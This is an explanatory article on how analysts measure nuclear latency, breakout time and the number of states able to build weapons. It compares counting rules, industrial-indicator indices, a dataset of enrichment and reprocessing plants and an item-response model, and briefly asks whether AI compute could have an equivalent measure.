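# Measuring nuclear latency and breakout time, and whether AI could have an equivalent

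## What do "nuclear latency" and "breakout time" mean?

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, whatever its intentions. Breakout time is a narrower measure of how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, starting from its existing stocks and plants. Political scientists use latency to compare countries, while governments have used breakout time to set the terms of negotiations, especially with Iran. Both ideas matter because the material at the core of a bomb is very hard to make, and a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make that material.

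### The material and how states make it

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Its atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which sustain the reaction. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing this material the most difficult step in building a weapon, and the safeguards specialist John Carlson (2022) still counts it as a major obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons. Analysts also watch production for a practical reason that Levite and Dalton (2026) give in their Carnegie Endowment study, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, which is that it is easier to observe and quantify than the other parts of a weapons programme.

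Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the only one of the two that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Most plants now do this with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift outward, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades, with the enriched gas passing from one machine to the next.

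The percentage of uranium-235 understates how close a state is to weapons-grade uranium. Enriching from the natural level of 0.7 percent to 5 percent takes most of the effort, because it removes nearly all the unwanted uranium-238 and leaves much less material to process. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that producing one kilogram of uranium at 93 percent requires 232 kg of natural uranium, but only 19.7 kg of reactor fuel at 5 percent or 1.55 kg of uranium at 60 percent. In separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of the effort of separating isotopes, 71 percent of the work is complete at 5 percent enrichment and 97 percent at 60 percent enrichment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that about 90 percent is complete at 20 percent enrichment.

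| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 93% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 232 kg | None |
| 5% | Fuel for most power reactors | 19.7 kg | 71% |
| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 4.7 kg | About 90% |
| 60% | Few civilian uses | 1.55 kg | 97% |
| 93% | Nuclear weapons | 1 kg | 100% |

Many power reactors run on fuel nearer 4 percent, and there the share is about two thirds.

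The 20 percent line comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Below it, uranium is "low enriched". At 20 percent and above, the IAEA classes uranium as "direct use" material, which a state could put into an explosive without enriching it further. The physics doesn't change abruptly at 20 percent. Holdren describes a bomb made of 20 percent uranium as theoretically possible but hardly practical, because it would need so much uranium.

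A state could build a bomb directly from uranium enriched to 60 percent, but the bomb would be less powerful or heavier. In a fairly simple design meant for 93 percent uranium, using the same mass of 60 percent material would cut the explosive yield to about a quarter, from 10–15 kilotons to 2.5–4. Using four times as much material would restore the yield, but Holdren expects the resulting bomb to be too heavy for a missile. Designers prefer "weapons-grade" uranium, enriched to 90 percent or more, because it makes a weapon compact, but a state in a hurry might use less enriched uranium.

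The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Holdren considers this step more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

Enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) plants can produce material for both reactors and bombs. By Holdren's figures, about 2,900 modern centrifuges could supply one large power reactor or enrich the uranium for roughly 15 bombs a year of the simplest kind, which need about 50 kg each. Wood and his co-authors explain that each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, so operators can feed a plant's own reactor fuel back into it and start producing weapons-grade uranium within days.

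### Latency, hedging and the threshold

States that wanted nuclear weapons have usually tried to build such plants in secret. A state that instead builds them openly, as part of a civilian fuel industry, has nuclear latency. Carlson adds that this does not show an intention to make weapons. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that enrich uranium and have no such intention.

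Scholars disagree about where latency begins. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) requires a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, and counts 32 states that have had one at some time. *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (Christopher Ford, 2024) defines latency much more broadly, as a continuum that includes almost any reasonably sophisticated country, since such a country could build a weapon if it really wanted to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a 2026 article on Iran, also treats latency as a spectrum, which runs from a country with a uranium mine and a research reactor to one with large enrichment and reprocessing plants, expertise in the right kind of explosives, and suitable missiles.

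Pilat reports in *Exploring Nuclear Latency* that specialists at a 2014 workshop in Washington disagreed in the same way. Some wanted a precise, agreed definition, and others thought a general one more useful. The choice affects measurement. A narrow definition produces a list that anyone can check, but it puts an industrial power without an ENR plant in the same class as a country with no nuclear industry. The wide definition avoids that mistake but has no obvious cutoff.

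Most of these writers agree that latency describes capability, not intent. They use "hedging" to mean deliberately keeping the option to build nuclear weapons without building them, which Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran, two scholars of proliferation, call "latency with intent". Levite and Dalton instead reserve "latency" for capabilities that a state has accumulated without any plan for a weapons option, which makes the label depend on a motive that outsiders can only infer. Their rough scale puts latent states more than two years from a weapon. Yet they judge that Japan, which has long had reprocessing technology, could probably develop weapons within months, and they see little public evidence that it has active plans to. Japan's capability and apparent motive therefore place it near opposite ends of their scale. It is simpler to measure latency by capability alone and assess motive separately.

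A threshold state is one with very high latency, but the term has no agreed cut-off. Levite and Dalton propose that such a state could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one, and they require a deliberate strategy as well as the means. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has used a much simpler test, under which enriching uranium to 60 percent is essentially enough. A country can therefore meet one definition but not the other.

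### Three clocks

In June 2025, as Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, estimates of how far Iran was from a bomb ranged from a week to three years. Much of that spread came from the estimates having different end points, rather than from disagreement about Iran.

The shortest estimate was a breakout time. General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, testified that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade material for a simple weapon in one week, CBS News reported. The second was the time to a device, which includes both producing the material and turning it into a bomb. Before the war, US intelligence agencies put this at around three to six months, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The longest, reported in Lillis and Cohen's *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*, was a US assessment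 that Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choosing. Even that estimate is for a single weapon. An arsenal would take more material and warheads, along with the crews, procedures and command system to operate them.

The difference between the first clock and the second is weaponization, which is all the work apart from producing the material. Engineers have to turn the enriched gas into metal, then cast and machine the metal into a core. In an implosion weapon, they surround the core with high explosive that must squeeze it rapidly and evenly. The IAEA allows only one to three weeks to convert a pure compound of highly enriched uranium into finished metal parts. But that figure assumes that the necessary workshops exist and that the rest of the device is already built and tested, so a state that had done none of this would need far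 longer.

A state can work on weaponization while it produces the material, so adding the two times together can overstate how long a bomb would take. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers set limits meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for one weapon. US intelligence thought that weaponization would also take a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the two jobs could proceed in parallel, so the total was about one year. A much shorter breakout time therefore need not bring the bomb much closer. If weaponization takes a year, cutting breakout time from a year to a week still leaves a working device a year away. However, the state gets the material earlier and can then move and hide it.

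All three times are measured from a decision the state may never take. In 2025 US intelligence judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and in May of that year the Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". The two judgements are consistent because the first concerns what Iran was doing and the second what it could do.

Breakout time also depends on how much material counts as "enough", and analysts usually use the IAEA's "significant quantity". This is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, set at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. Because the uranium figure counts only uranium-235, it corresponds to about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent, or 42 kg at 60 percent. Inspectors use the significant quantity as an accounting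 convention to set how large a loss their checks at a plant must be able to detect. It includes an allowance for waste in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction. Some real designs need less material and others need more. Holdren gives 20–25 kg of 93 percent uranium for an implosion weapon and about 50 kg for the simpler gun type, which fires one piece of uranium into another.

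### Two families of measure

Attempts to measure latency and breakout time fall into two groups. The first compares many states over decades, either by counting those that meet some test or by combining several indicators into an index. For example, *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, and that only 10 of them went on to acquire arsenals. Such data can help show whether latent states are attacked less often, or why some of them stop short of a bomb, but they don't measure how many weeks a government would have to respond to a breakout.

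The other family estimates the breakout time of one programme at one moment, based on its centrifuges and its stock of uranium. Such estimates go out of date quickly. The 2015 agreement secured a breakout time of at least a year for Iran, but by March 2022 it had fallen to as little as one week, according to US government figures in the Congressional Research Service report. A yes-or-no index of enrichment capability would have shown no change, since Iran could enrich uranium throughout. However, time estimates are of little use for a country that has no enrichment plant.

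A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence. Some states have large amounts of civilian computing capacity and many skilled AI workers, and it might be possible to estimate how long one of them would need to obtain a specified dangerous AI capability from that base. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is the obvious candidate for a counterpart to separative work in enrichment. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces, improves over time, whereas the separative work needed for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium depends only on the concentrations involved and is the same for every generation of centrifuge.

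## How many states could build a nuclear weapon, and how has that been counted?

Published estimates range from five states to 69. Analysts applied different tests, several of which did not cover whether a state could make fissile material.

The figure of five comes from Nelson and Sprecher (2010). According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, that study counted states without nuclear weapons that could make nuclear fuel in large-scale production plants, and found only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. It left out states such as South Africa that could make bomb material on a smaller scale.

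The figure of 69 goes back to the physicist Frank Barnaby, who implied in 2004 that any country with a civil nuclear programme has the capacity to build a weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach estimate that this could mean as many as 69 countries. They also found that 69 countries had built a research reactor, a small reactor for experiments and training like the one Jamaica operates.

A figure of 40 states also circulates widely, but many people who repeat it omit the condition that those states would need fissile material. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traced the figure to a September 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. ElBaradei told the agency's General Conference that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, and that "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying on their good intentions.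 The Austrian government later changed "know-how" to "technical capability". Greenpeace went further and cited ElBaradei for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. In 2006, he warned that another 20 or 30 states might become "virtual nuclear weapon States" if more countries acquired their own ENR plants, and several writers cited this as the number that already existed.

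A count also depends on how much time it allows. In 1977 a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that nine states without nuclear weapons could build a first bomb within a year, and 24 within four years. The nine, which included Japan, West Germany, Belgium and Sweden, already had full access to fissile material. The other 15 had a reactor, but their only fissile material was inside reactors and spent fuel, so they would need most of the four years to build a reprocessing plant. The team estimated that the remaining states would need at least six years.

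Some of the disagreement comes from which years and states are counted, rather than how demanding the test is. Fuhrmann and Tkach's figure of 31 covers every country that operated an enrichment or reprocessing plant at any time from 1939 to 2012. It includes ten states that went on to build weapons, and without them it falls to 21. The number operating such plants in a single year peaked at 22 in 1987, again including nuclear-armed states. Nelson and Sprecher's figure of five covers only unarmed states at a single moment, so it is not directly comparable with the 31.

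The political scientists Stephen Meyer and Richard Stoll used industrial statistics to count the states that could build a nuclear weapon. Meyer counted 34 in 1982, and Stoll, who updated Meyer's data, counted 48 in 1992.

| Count | Source | Period | What a state needed in order to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nelson and Sprecher | About 2010 | Large-scale plants for nuclear fuel, and no nuclear weapons |
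| 9 | Wohlstetter | 1977 | Full access to fissile material, and no nuclear weapons |
| 22 | Fuhrmann and Tkach | 1987 | An ENR plant in operation that year |
| 31 | Fuhrmann and Tkach | Any time from 1939 to 2012 | An ENR plant |
| 34 | Meyer | 1982 | Ten industrial and technical indicators, including uranium deposits |
| 40 or more | ElBaradei | 2004 | Know-how, with or without fissile material |
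| 48 | Stoll | 1992 | Meyer's indicators, but with uranium taken for granted |
| Up to 69 | Barnaby | 2004 | A civil nuclear programme |

### Steel, acid and car factories

Meyer's 1984 book, *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, set the pattern for two decades of quantitative work. He wanted to list the countries with the latent capability to manufacture nuclear weapons, but he could not directly measure whether a country's engineers were good enough. He therefore used surrogate indicators, which are easily observed signs that a country has a capability. A country that had run a research reactor for three years presumably had some nuclear engineers. One that manufactured cars, or that assembled them and also made radios or television sets, presumably had people who could work with electronics and explosives.

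Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the list in 2007. Sagan sets the two versions side by side:

| What a weapons programme needs | Meyer's indicator | Jo and Gartzke's indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits | Known deposits, or uranium already obtained for a reactor |
| Mining experience | Part of the labour force in mining | None |
| Metallurgists | Crude steel production | Crude steel or aluminium production |
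| Steel | Crude steel production | None |
| Construction workers | Steel and cement production | None |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulfuric acid production | Same |
| Nitric acid | Nitric acid production, or sulfuric acid and nitrogen fertiliser production | Same |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts of generating capacity | 200 megawatts, or production equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of oil |
| Nuclear engineers, physicists and chemists | Three years of operating a research reactor | Same |
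| Electronics and explosives specialists | Car manufacture, or car assembly plus radio or television manufacture | Car manufacture or assembly, plus radio or television manufacture |

Most of these would be useful to a weapons programme. Nitric acid, for example, is used to make high explosives and to dissolve spent fuel for reprocessing. But the ten indicators overlap heavily. Steel output alone counts towards three of them, and acid production towards two more, so a country with a steelworks, a cement works and a chemical plant already met half of Meyer's indicators.

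Stoll kept the list but, for all years after 1970, dropped Meyer's requirement that a country have uranium deposits, a change Sagan describes as hidden yet significant. Stoll's reason was "the ease with which any country may purchase" uranium on the world market (quoted in McKinney 2019, *Reactive Latency*). His count for 1992 was 14 higher than Meyer's for 1982. Some of that increase may be real, since countries industrialised during those ten years, and some comes from the new rule. We can't tell how much comes from each using the two totals alone.

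Stoll had a point that a country can buy natural uranium on the market. The hard part is enriching it or turning it into plutonium, and Meyer's list included no test for either ability. The uranium rule was the only one of the ten that concerned nuclear material, so without it a state could pass with no source of material.

Stoll also claimed that each indicator is necessary for producing nuclear weapons. Sagan gives a counterexample. North Korea removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991, as the IAEA later discovered. Yet Stoll's data for 1992 class it as incapable, because it fell short on nitric acid, chemical engineers and electronics specialists. Either a weapons programme can do without these things, or North Korea had them and the surrogates failed to detect them.

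### Colombia gets full marks

Jo and Gartzke tried to fix some of these problems. They dropped mining, steel and construction as "too easily available to be thresholds", and they stopped assuming that every state had uranium. They also gave each country one point for each of the seven remaining indicators it met, for a score from 0 to 7. This improves on a pass-or-fail test because it distinguishes a country that misses one indicator from a country that misses all of them.

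In their data for 2001, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the highest possible score. A middle-income country could reach it with ordinary industry and a research reactor. Producing crude steel earns the point for metallurgists. Producing sulfuric acid earns the point for chemical engineers and, along with nitrogen fertiliser, the one for nitric acid. The electricity threshold is 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the output of one large power reactor. A car assembly line and a radio factory together earn the point for explosives specialists. A research reactor can earn the last two points by itself, one for three years of operation and one for the uranium in its fuel, which the country may have bought abroad.

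None of the seven points requires the ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and the four countries could not make fissile material. Fuhrmann and Tkach note that these countries had research reactors but no nuclear power stations, and that they lacked the people to build bomb-related plants themselves.

Sagan reports which indicators several other countries were missing in the same year, and their scores follow from that:

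| Country in 2001 | Indicators missing | Score out of 7 | Nuclear experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | None | 7 | A research reactor |
| South Africa | Chemical engineers, nitric acid | 5 | Built six weapons in the 1980s and later dismantled them |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Uranium, nuclear engineers | 5 | None |
| North Korea | Chemical engineers, nitric acid, explosives specialists | 4 | Had separated plutonium, and tested a weapon in 2006 |

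The order is nearly the reverse of what it should be. South Africa still held between 450 and 600 kg of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection in 2002, yet it tied with a country that had never run a reactor. North Korea and South Africa are two of the ten countries that have ever built nuclear weapons, so a measure of the capacity to build them should get those cases right first.

Sagan's explanation is that these scholars were measuring "nuclear self-sufficiency", which is how far a state could run a weapons programme without outside help. He distinguishes this from nuclear latency, which he defines as how quickly a state could develop a weapon from where it stands. Stoll's definition is a measure of self-sufficiency because it depends on whether a state could support "a wholly indigenous weapons program". No state has ever built a bomb without outside help. Even the United States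 and the Soviet Union had help from foreign scientists, and the Soviet Union also had spies in other countries' programmes.

The confusion also affected the debate over controls on nuclear technology. Jacques Hymans, in a well-known book on the psychology of proliferation, relied on Stoll's figures to argue that these controls were "clearly of declining utility" because so many states were already capable of building a weapon. But if most of the 48 could not make fissile material, controls on the plants that make it may have been working rather well, which is roughly how Sagan reads the evidence.

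One advantage of surrogate indicators is that they can rank countries that have never built an ENR plant. Steel and chemistry are relevant to judging which countries could eventually build a weapon over ten or fifteen years, but they are of little use for distinguishing a country that is months away from one that is a decade away.

### Counting the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach measured latency more directly, by identifying enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) plants. Each entry in their Nuclear Latency dataset is one plant, and they determine a country's status from the plants it has.

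The researchers couldn't search every country equally closely, so they began with the 69 that had operated a research reactor. They reasoned that a country that had never operated one was very unlikely to have built an enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plant, though the dataset misses any that did. For each of the 69, they searched trade journals such as *Nucleonics Week*, the IAEA's database of fuel-cycle plants, and other open sources. They included a plant only if it had at least two independent sources, and most had five or more. They ruled out a country only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. That eliminated 38 countries and left 31.

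The number of plants depends heavily on what counts as one. The dataset includes any plant on which construction began, finished or not. Oak Ridge in Tennessee counts as two plants because the United States enriched uranium there by two different methods during the Second World War. A Russian complex in Siberia also counts as two because it switched from an older enrichment method to centrifuges in the early 1970s. Iran's workshop in Tehran and its Natanz site, where the work moved in the early 2000s, are counted separately too. These rules are reasonable, but they make the number of plants a poor guide to output. Iran is one of seven countries with ten or more plants, along with the United States and Russia, which made enough material for tens of thousands of weapons.

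For each plant, the dataset gives the dates of construction and operation, the enrichment or reprocessing method, and the size. It uses the IAEA's three sizes: laboratory plants test whether a process works, pilot plants are forerunners of industrial ones, and commercial plants run at industrial scale. Other variables record whether more than one country owned the plant and whether it was under safeguards, meaning subject to inspection by the IAEA or a regional body. The safeguards variable follows the official lists, so a plant can count as safeguarded even if it is never inspected. The IAEA doesn't usually inspect the listed American plants because it lacks the money.

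Three of the codings involve more judgement:

- A plant is military if sources tie it to a weapons programme, if it made or was meant to make material for bombs, or if the armed forces took part in building or running it.
- It is covert if construction started without the outside world knowing.
- It has foreign assistance if another state approved the transfer of key parts or technology. A private firm's unauthorised sale doesn't count, and nor does a supply of uranium. The centrifuge parts that Iran got through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan do count, although how far Pakistan's government approved of that trade is disputed.

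The published article reports 241 plants in 31 countries. The number in operation rose throughout the Cold War to a peak of 99 in 1987, then fell sharply as Moscow and Washington dismantled much of their weapons complexes. The number of countries operating them has changed much less since the early 1970s. About 60 percent of the plants had military uses, and the United States and Russia account for nearly 40 percent of those. Twenty-two of the 31 countries built at least one plant partly for military purposes, and 21 built at least one in secret.

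Foreign governments helped with 70 plants, or 29 percent of the total, but 27 of the 31 countries had such help with at least one. This suggests that the domestic steel and chemical industries used as surrogate indicators were seldom the only reason a country could build these plants. Many of the countries that had help then built further plants on their own.

The downloadable dataset has a different total. Version 1.2, which researchers generally use, has 253 rows (Fuhrmann, 2016, *Nuclear Latency Dataset*). It also flags codings where the evidence on a plant's military role or foreign help was ambiguous.

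### Small plants, closed plants and hidden ones

In their analysis of military disputes, Fuhrmann and Tkach count a state without nuclear weapons as latent in any year in which it operates at least one enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plant of any size. They concede that some readers will find this a strong assumption, and individual entries in their data show why.

Algeria's one entry is a hot cell (a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material) at Ain Oussera, according to *nl_1.2_df*, a software package's guide to the file. The data class it as a laboratory reprocessing plant that opened in 1992 and has no closing date, so the simple rule counts Algeria as latent ever since, just as it does Japan. Australia has two laboratory enrichment plants, which ran from 1972 to 1983 and from 1992 to 2007. The rule therefore counts Australia as latent for eleven years, not latent for the next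 nine, and latent again for fifteen, although its scientists presumably retained some of their knowledge during the gap.

The simple rule has the opposite problem with Belgium. It drops Belgium in 1974, when the country's only plant, a pilot reprocessing plant at Mol, stopped operating. Three years later, Wohlstetter's team put Belgium among the nine states that could have a bomb within a year, because they judged it had full access to fissile material. A state can also get material from a stock left over from a closed plant, which the rule ignores.

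About 40 percent of the 241 plants are laboratories, so whether to count small plants matters a lot. The dataset records each plant's size, so small ones are easy to exclude, but size is an imperfect guide to weapons potential. Israel and North Korea made enough material for bombs without a commercial plant. When Italy sold Iraq a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility in the late 1970s, officials in the United States and elsewhere worried that it would let Saddam Hussein build weapons.

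Governments have also tried to get political use out of very small plants. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter in a later book by Fuhrmann, opens with a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, who warned in 1977 that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia's small reprocessing facility near Belgrade could produce only laboratory amounts of plutonium. Such political use may be a reason to keep these states in a study of diplomacy, but it doesn't bring them closer to a bomb, so a count of states that could build one should probably exclude them.

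*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) uses a new database of about 250 sites in 33 countries, which Fuhrmann compiled with research assistants and nuclear engineers. Fuhrmann distinguishes partial latency, the ability to produce fissile material in gram quantities, from full latency, the ability to produce enough for at least one bomb. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review in the *Journal of Peace Research*, 13 countries reached only partial latency, ten reached full latency without building weapons, and ten built weapons.

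Of the 23 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plants and never built a bomb, 13 could only ever make grams of material, when a bomb takes kilograms. The claim that latency is three times as common as nuclear weapons is correct only if those 13 count as latent. If they don't, 20 countries have at some time been able to make enough material for a bomb, and half of them went on to build one.

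Not every country that tries to build a plant succeeds. Sagan reproduces figures from a 2005 study by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on how many countries had produced more than gram quantities with each technology. Of the 19 countries interested in reprocessing, 13 had done so, as had seven of the 18 interested in centrifuges.

Secret plants are harder to correct for, since nobody knows how many are missing. Fuhrmann and Tkach think the number is small because journalists have a fairly good record of exposing such plants. They expect any that remain hidden to be recent and to belong to states already under suspicion, and they name Iran as a possibility. The data are probably missing more plants from later years. A secret plant is added under its original starting date once it is discovered, and there have been decades to discover plants from the 1970s but there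 was almost no time to discover those from just before 2012. A dip in the final years of the series could therefore be a real decline or just a delay in discovery.

This also makes the dataset better informed than any government was at the time. Wohlstetter's 1977 list puts Israel among the countries that had a reactor but no separated material and were four years from a bomb. Historians now generally date Israel's first weapons to the late 1960s. An analyst using the same kind of open sources in 1977 could not have coded Israel correctly for that year, as a scholar can today.

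The 2024 book has better categories than the 2015 article, but its coverage still stops in 2012, so it leaves out Iran's enrichment to 60 percent and the 2025 attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Only partial lists exist for the present. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, August 2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that have the means to make fissile material, but Fuhrmann chose them as the best placed to gain influence from it, not as a full count. The RSIS commentary from the same year adds Argentina and Brazil. A researcher who wanted the total for 2026 would have to code the last 14 years by hand. Iran would be hard to classify, because the simple rule depends on whether it still has an enrichment plant in operation and ignores any enriched uranium it may still hold.

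## Can many indicators be combined into one score of nuclear capability?

Researchers can combine many indicators into one score, and can use a statistical model to estimate how much weight to give each one. Such a score can rank countries, but it doesn't show how long any of them would need to build a weapon.

The simplest method is to add up the indicators, as Jo and Gartzke did for their index from 0 to 7. Their *Codebook and Data Notes* (2006), which covers 192 countries up to 2002, gives a country one point for known uranium deposits and one for three years of running a research reactor. If the list included enrichment plants, having one would also add just one point, even though it is much better evidence that a country could make a bomb. The total also has no margin of error, even though a country may be missing a point only because of poor statistics.

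Better indicators help but may not be enough. Suppose the index gave one more point each for having a reactor, separating plutonium, exploring nuclear weapons and actively pursuing them. North Korea, which scored 4 in 2001, would gain all four points and reach 8. Colombia, which scored 7, would gain one for its research reactor and also reach 8. To rank North Korea higher, someone would have to decide that separating plutonium counts for more than making steel.

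Jo and Gartzke tried other ways of building their index and found no substantive change in their results. They also report that their index has a correlation of 0.987 with one based on Meyer's ten indicators and 0.910 with Stoll's data, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are weaker support for the index than they appear, because all three measures rely on the same kind of industrial statistics and are likely to share errors.

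### Indicators as test questions

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that existing measures implicitly treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error. Their alternative uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. Testers can't observe a student's ability directly, so they infer it from the student's answers, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Luby (2023), in *An alternative statistical framework for measuring proficiency*, applies the same methods to fingerprint examiners, since a plain percentage of correct answers ignores how hard each comparison was.

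In ν-CLEAR the test takers are countries and the questions are indicators, such as whether a country has an enrichment plant. The unobserved trait is what Smith and Spaniel call nuclear proficiency. The standard two-parameter model of this kind is:

P(indicator present) = logistic(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the country's proficiency in a given year.
- b is the indicator's difficulty, meaning the level of proficiency at which a country has an even chance of having it.
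- a is the indicator's discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises with proficiency. Each one-point rise in θ multiplies the odds by e^a, which is about 7.4 if a is 2 but only about 1.6 if a is 0.5.

The scale for θ is arbitrary. Researchers usually set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average and doesn't correspond to any physical quantity.

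Researchers estimate a and b together with the countries' scores, from the pattern of yes and no answers. An indicator gets a high a if it is common among countries that do well on the other indicators and rare among the rest, and a low a if it is almost as common among the rest. Smith and Spaniel take a Bayesian approach, according to Alyssa Martinec's slides on their article. Researchers using this approach start with a rough assumption about which scores are plausible and update it with the data, which gives each country a range of probable scores.

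### Equal totals, different scores

An invented example with three indicators and two states shows how this differs from adding up:

| Indicator | a | b | Chance of having it at θ = 0 | Chance at θ = 2 | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium deposits | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 73% | Yes | No |
| Steel production | 1 | −1 | 73% | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Enrichment plant | 2 | 1.5 | 5% | 73% | No | Yes |

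Both states have two of the three indicators, so a simple index gives each of them a 2. The model in effect adds up the a values instead, which gives State A 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and State B 1 + 2 = 3. If we assume that proficiency across all states follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, these totals correspond to an estimated proficiency of about 0.2 for State A and about 1.1 for State B.

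Those estimates are very uncertain, with standard deviations of about 0.8 for State A and 0.7 for State B. The probability that State B is more proficient than State A is only about 79 percent. The estimates are based on only three indicators, and adding more would normally reduce the uncertainty.

State B comes out ahead because the indicators differ in a, not because an enrichment plant is difficult to build. If all three indicators had the same a, the two states would get identical scores, because State B's credit for having something difficult would be exactly offset by the penalty for lacking something easier. This model therefore improves on a simple total only to the extent that some indicators track proficiency more closely than others. Specialists in psychological testing still argue about when a simple total is good enough. In *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma, Ellis and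 Borsboom (2024) answer two responses to their earlier article on the merits of the simple total.

### What went into ν-CLEAR

The ν-CLEAR data file has 8,086 rows, each for one country in one year, and 16 yes-or-no indicators, according to *v_clear_df*, a software package's guide to the file. Seven of the indicators correspond to the seven in Jo and Gartzke's index. The other nine are much closer to a weapon:

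- heavy-water reactors, and reactors of other types
- uranium enrichment and reprocessing
- submarines
- exploring nuclear weapons, pursuing them, testing them and having them.

For the United States, the longer list captures progress that the seven older indicators miss. The country met six of those seven in 1938, lacking only nuclear engineers, and met the same six in 1943, so an index built from them would not have changed. But the file also records weapons exploration from 1939, enrichment from 1941, active pursuit of a weapon from 1942 and reprocessing from 1943. A simple count of all 16 indicators therefore rises from 6 to 10. Much of the improvement over the older indices thus comes from better indicators and doesn't depend on a statistical model.

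Smith and Spaniel report that their estimates fit known patterns of nuclear proficiency and capture more nuance than existing measures. According to Martinec's slides, weapons exploration, reprocessing and power plants were relatively noisy indicators. The result for reprocessing is surprising because reprocessing yields material for bombs. One possible reason is that a country can be highly proficient without much reprocessing, as Pakistan was when it built its first weapons with enriched uranium. Another is that a yes-or-no indicator counts a laboratory the same as an industrial plant. A noisy indicator can still matter a great deal in a particular case. The ability to reprocess may reveal little about the rest of a country's nuclear industry but still be what allows that country to build a bomb.

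Jo and Gartzke chose yes-or-no indicators because they saw no clear way to set thresholds for quantities such as steel output. A latent-variable model can weight those indicators better, but it can't recover the information about size that the yes-or-no coding left out.

As Martinec points out, ν-CLEAR also doesn't model dependence between the activities. The standard model assumes that once a country's proficiency is known, having one indicator doesn't change the probability of having another. That is doubtful here, because one acid plant may count towards two indicators. The model would then treat the plant as two separate pieces of evidence, making the estimate look more precise than it should. ν-CLEAR doesn't explicitly model change over time either. A model that treats each year separately can't use the previous year's evidence, so it may miss the expertise that remains after a plant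 closes.

Even an imperfect estimate of uncertainty is useful to researchers studying, for example, whether proficient countries get into fewer military disputes. If they treat a noisy score as exact, they will usually be too confident in their result, and in the simplest case they will also underestimate the size of the effect. Smith and Spaniel show how to account for this by revisiting existing results with their own measure. A common method is to draw many plausible scores for each country, repeat the analysis with each set and combine the results. If the finding appears with only some sets, the combined result will reflect that uncertainty.

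### A score based on expert judgement

Analysts can also assign the points themselves. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, does this for Iran. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2025), in *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, gave the country 157 points out of 180 in April 2025, two months before Israel attacked its nuclear sites. The score has six parts worth up to 30 points each:

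| Part | February 2024 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | 28 | 20 | −8 |
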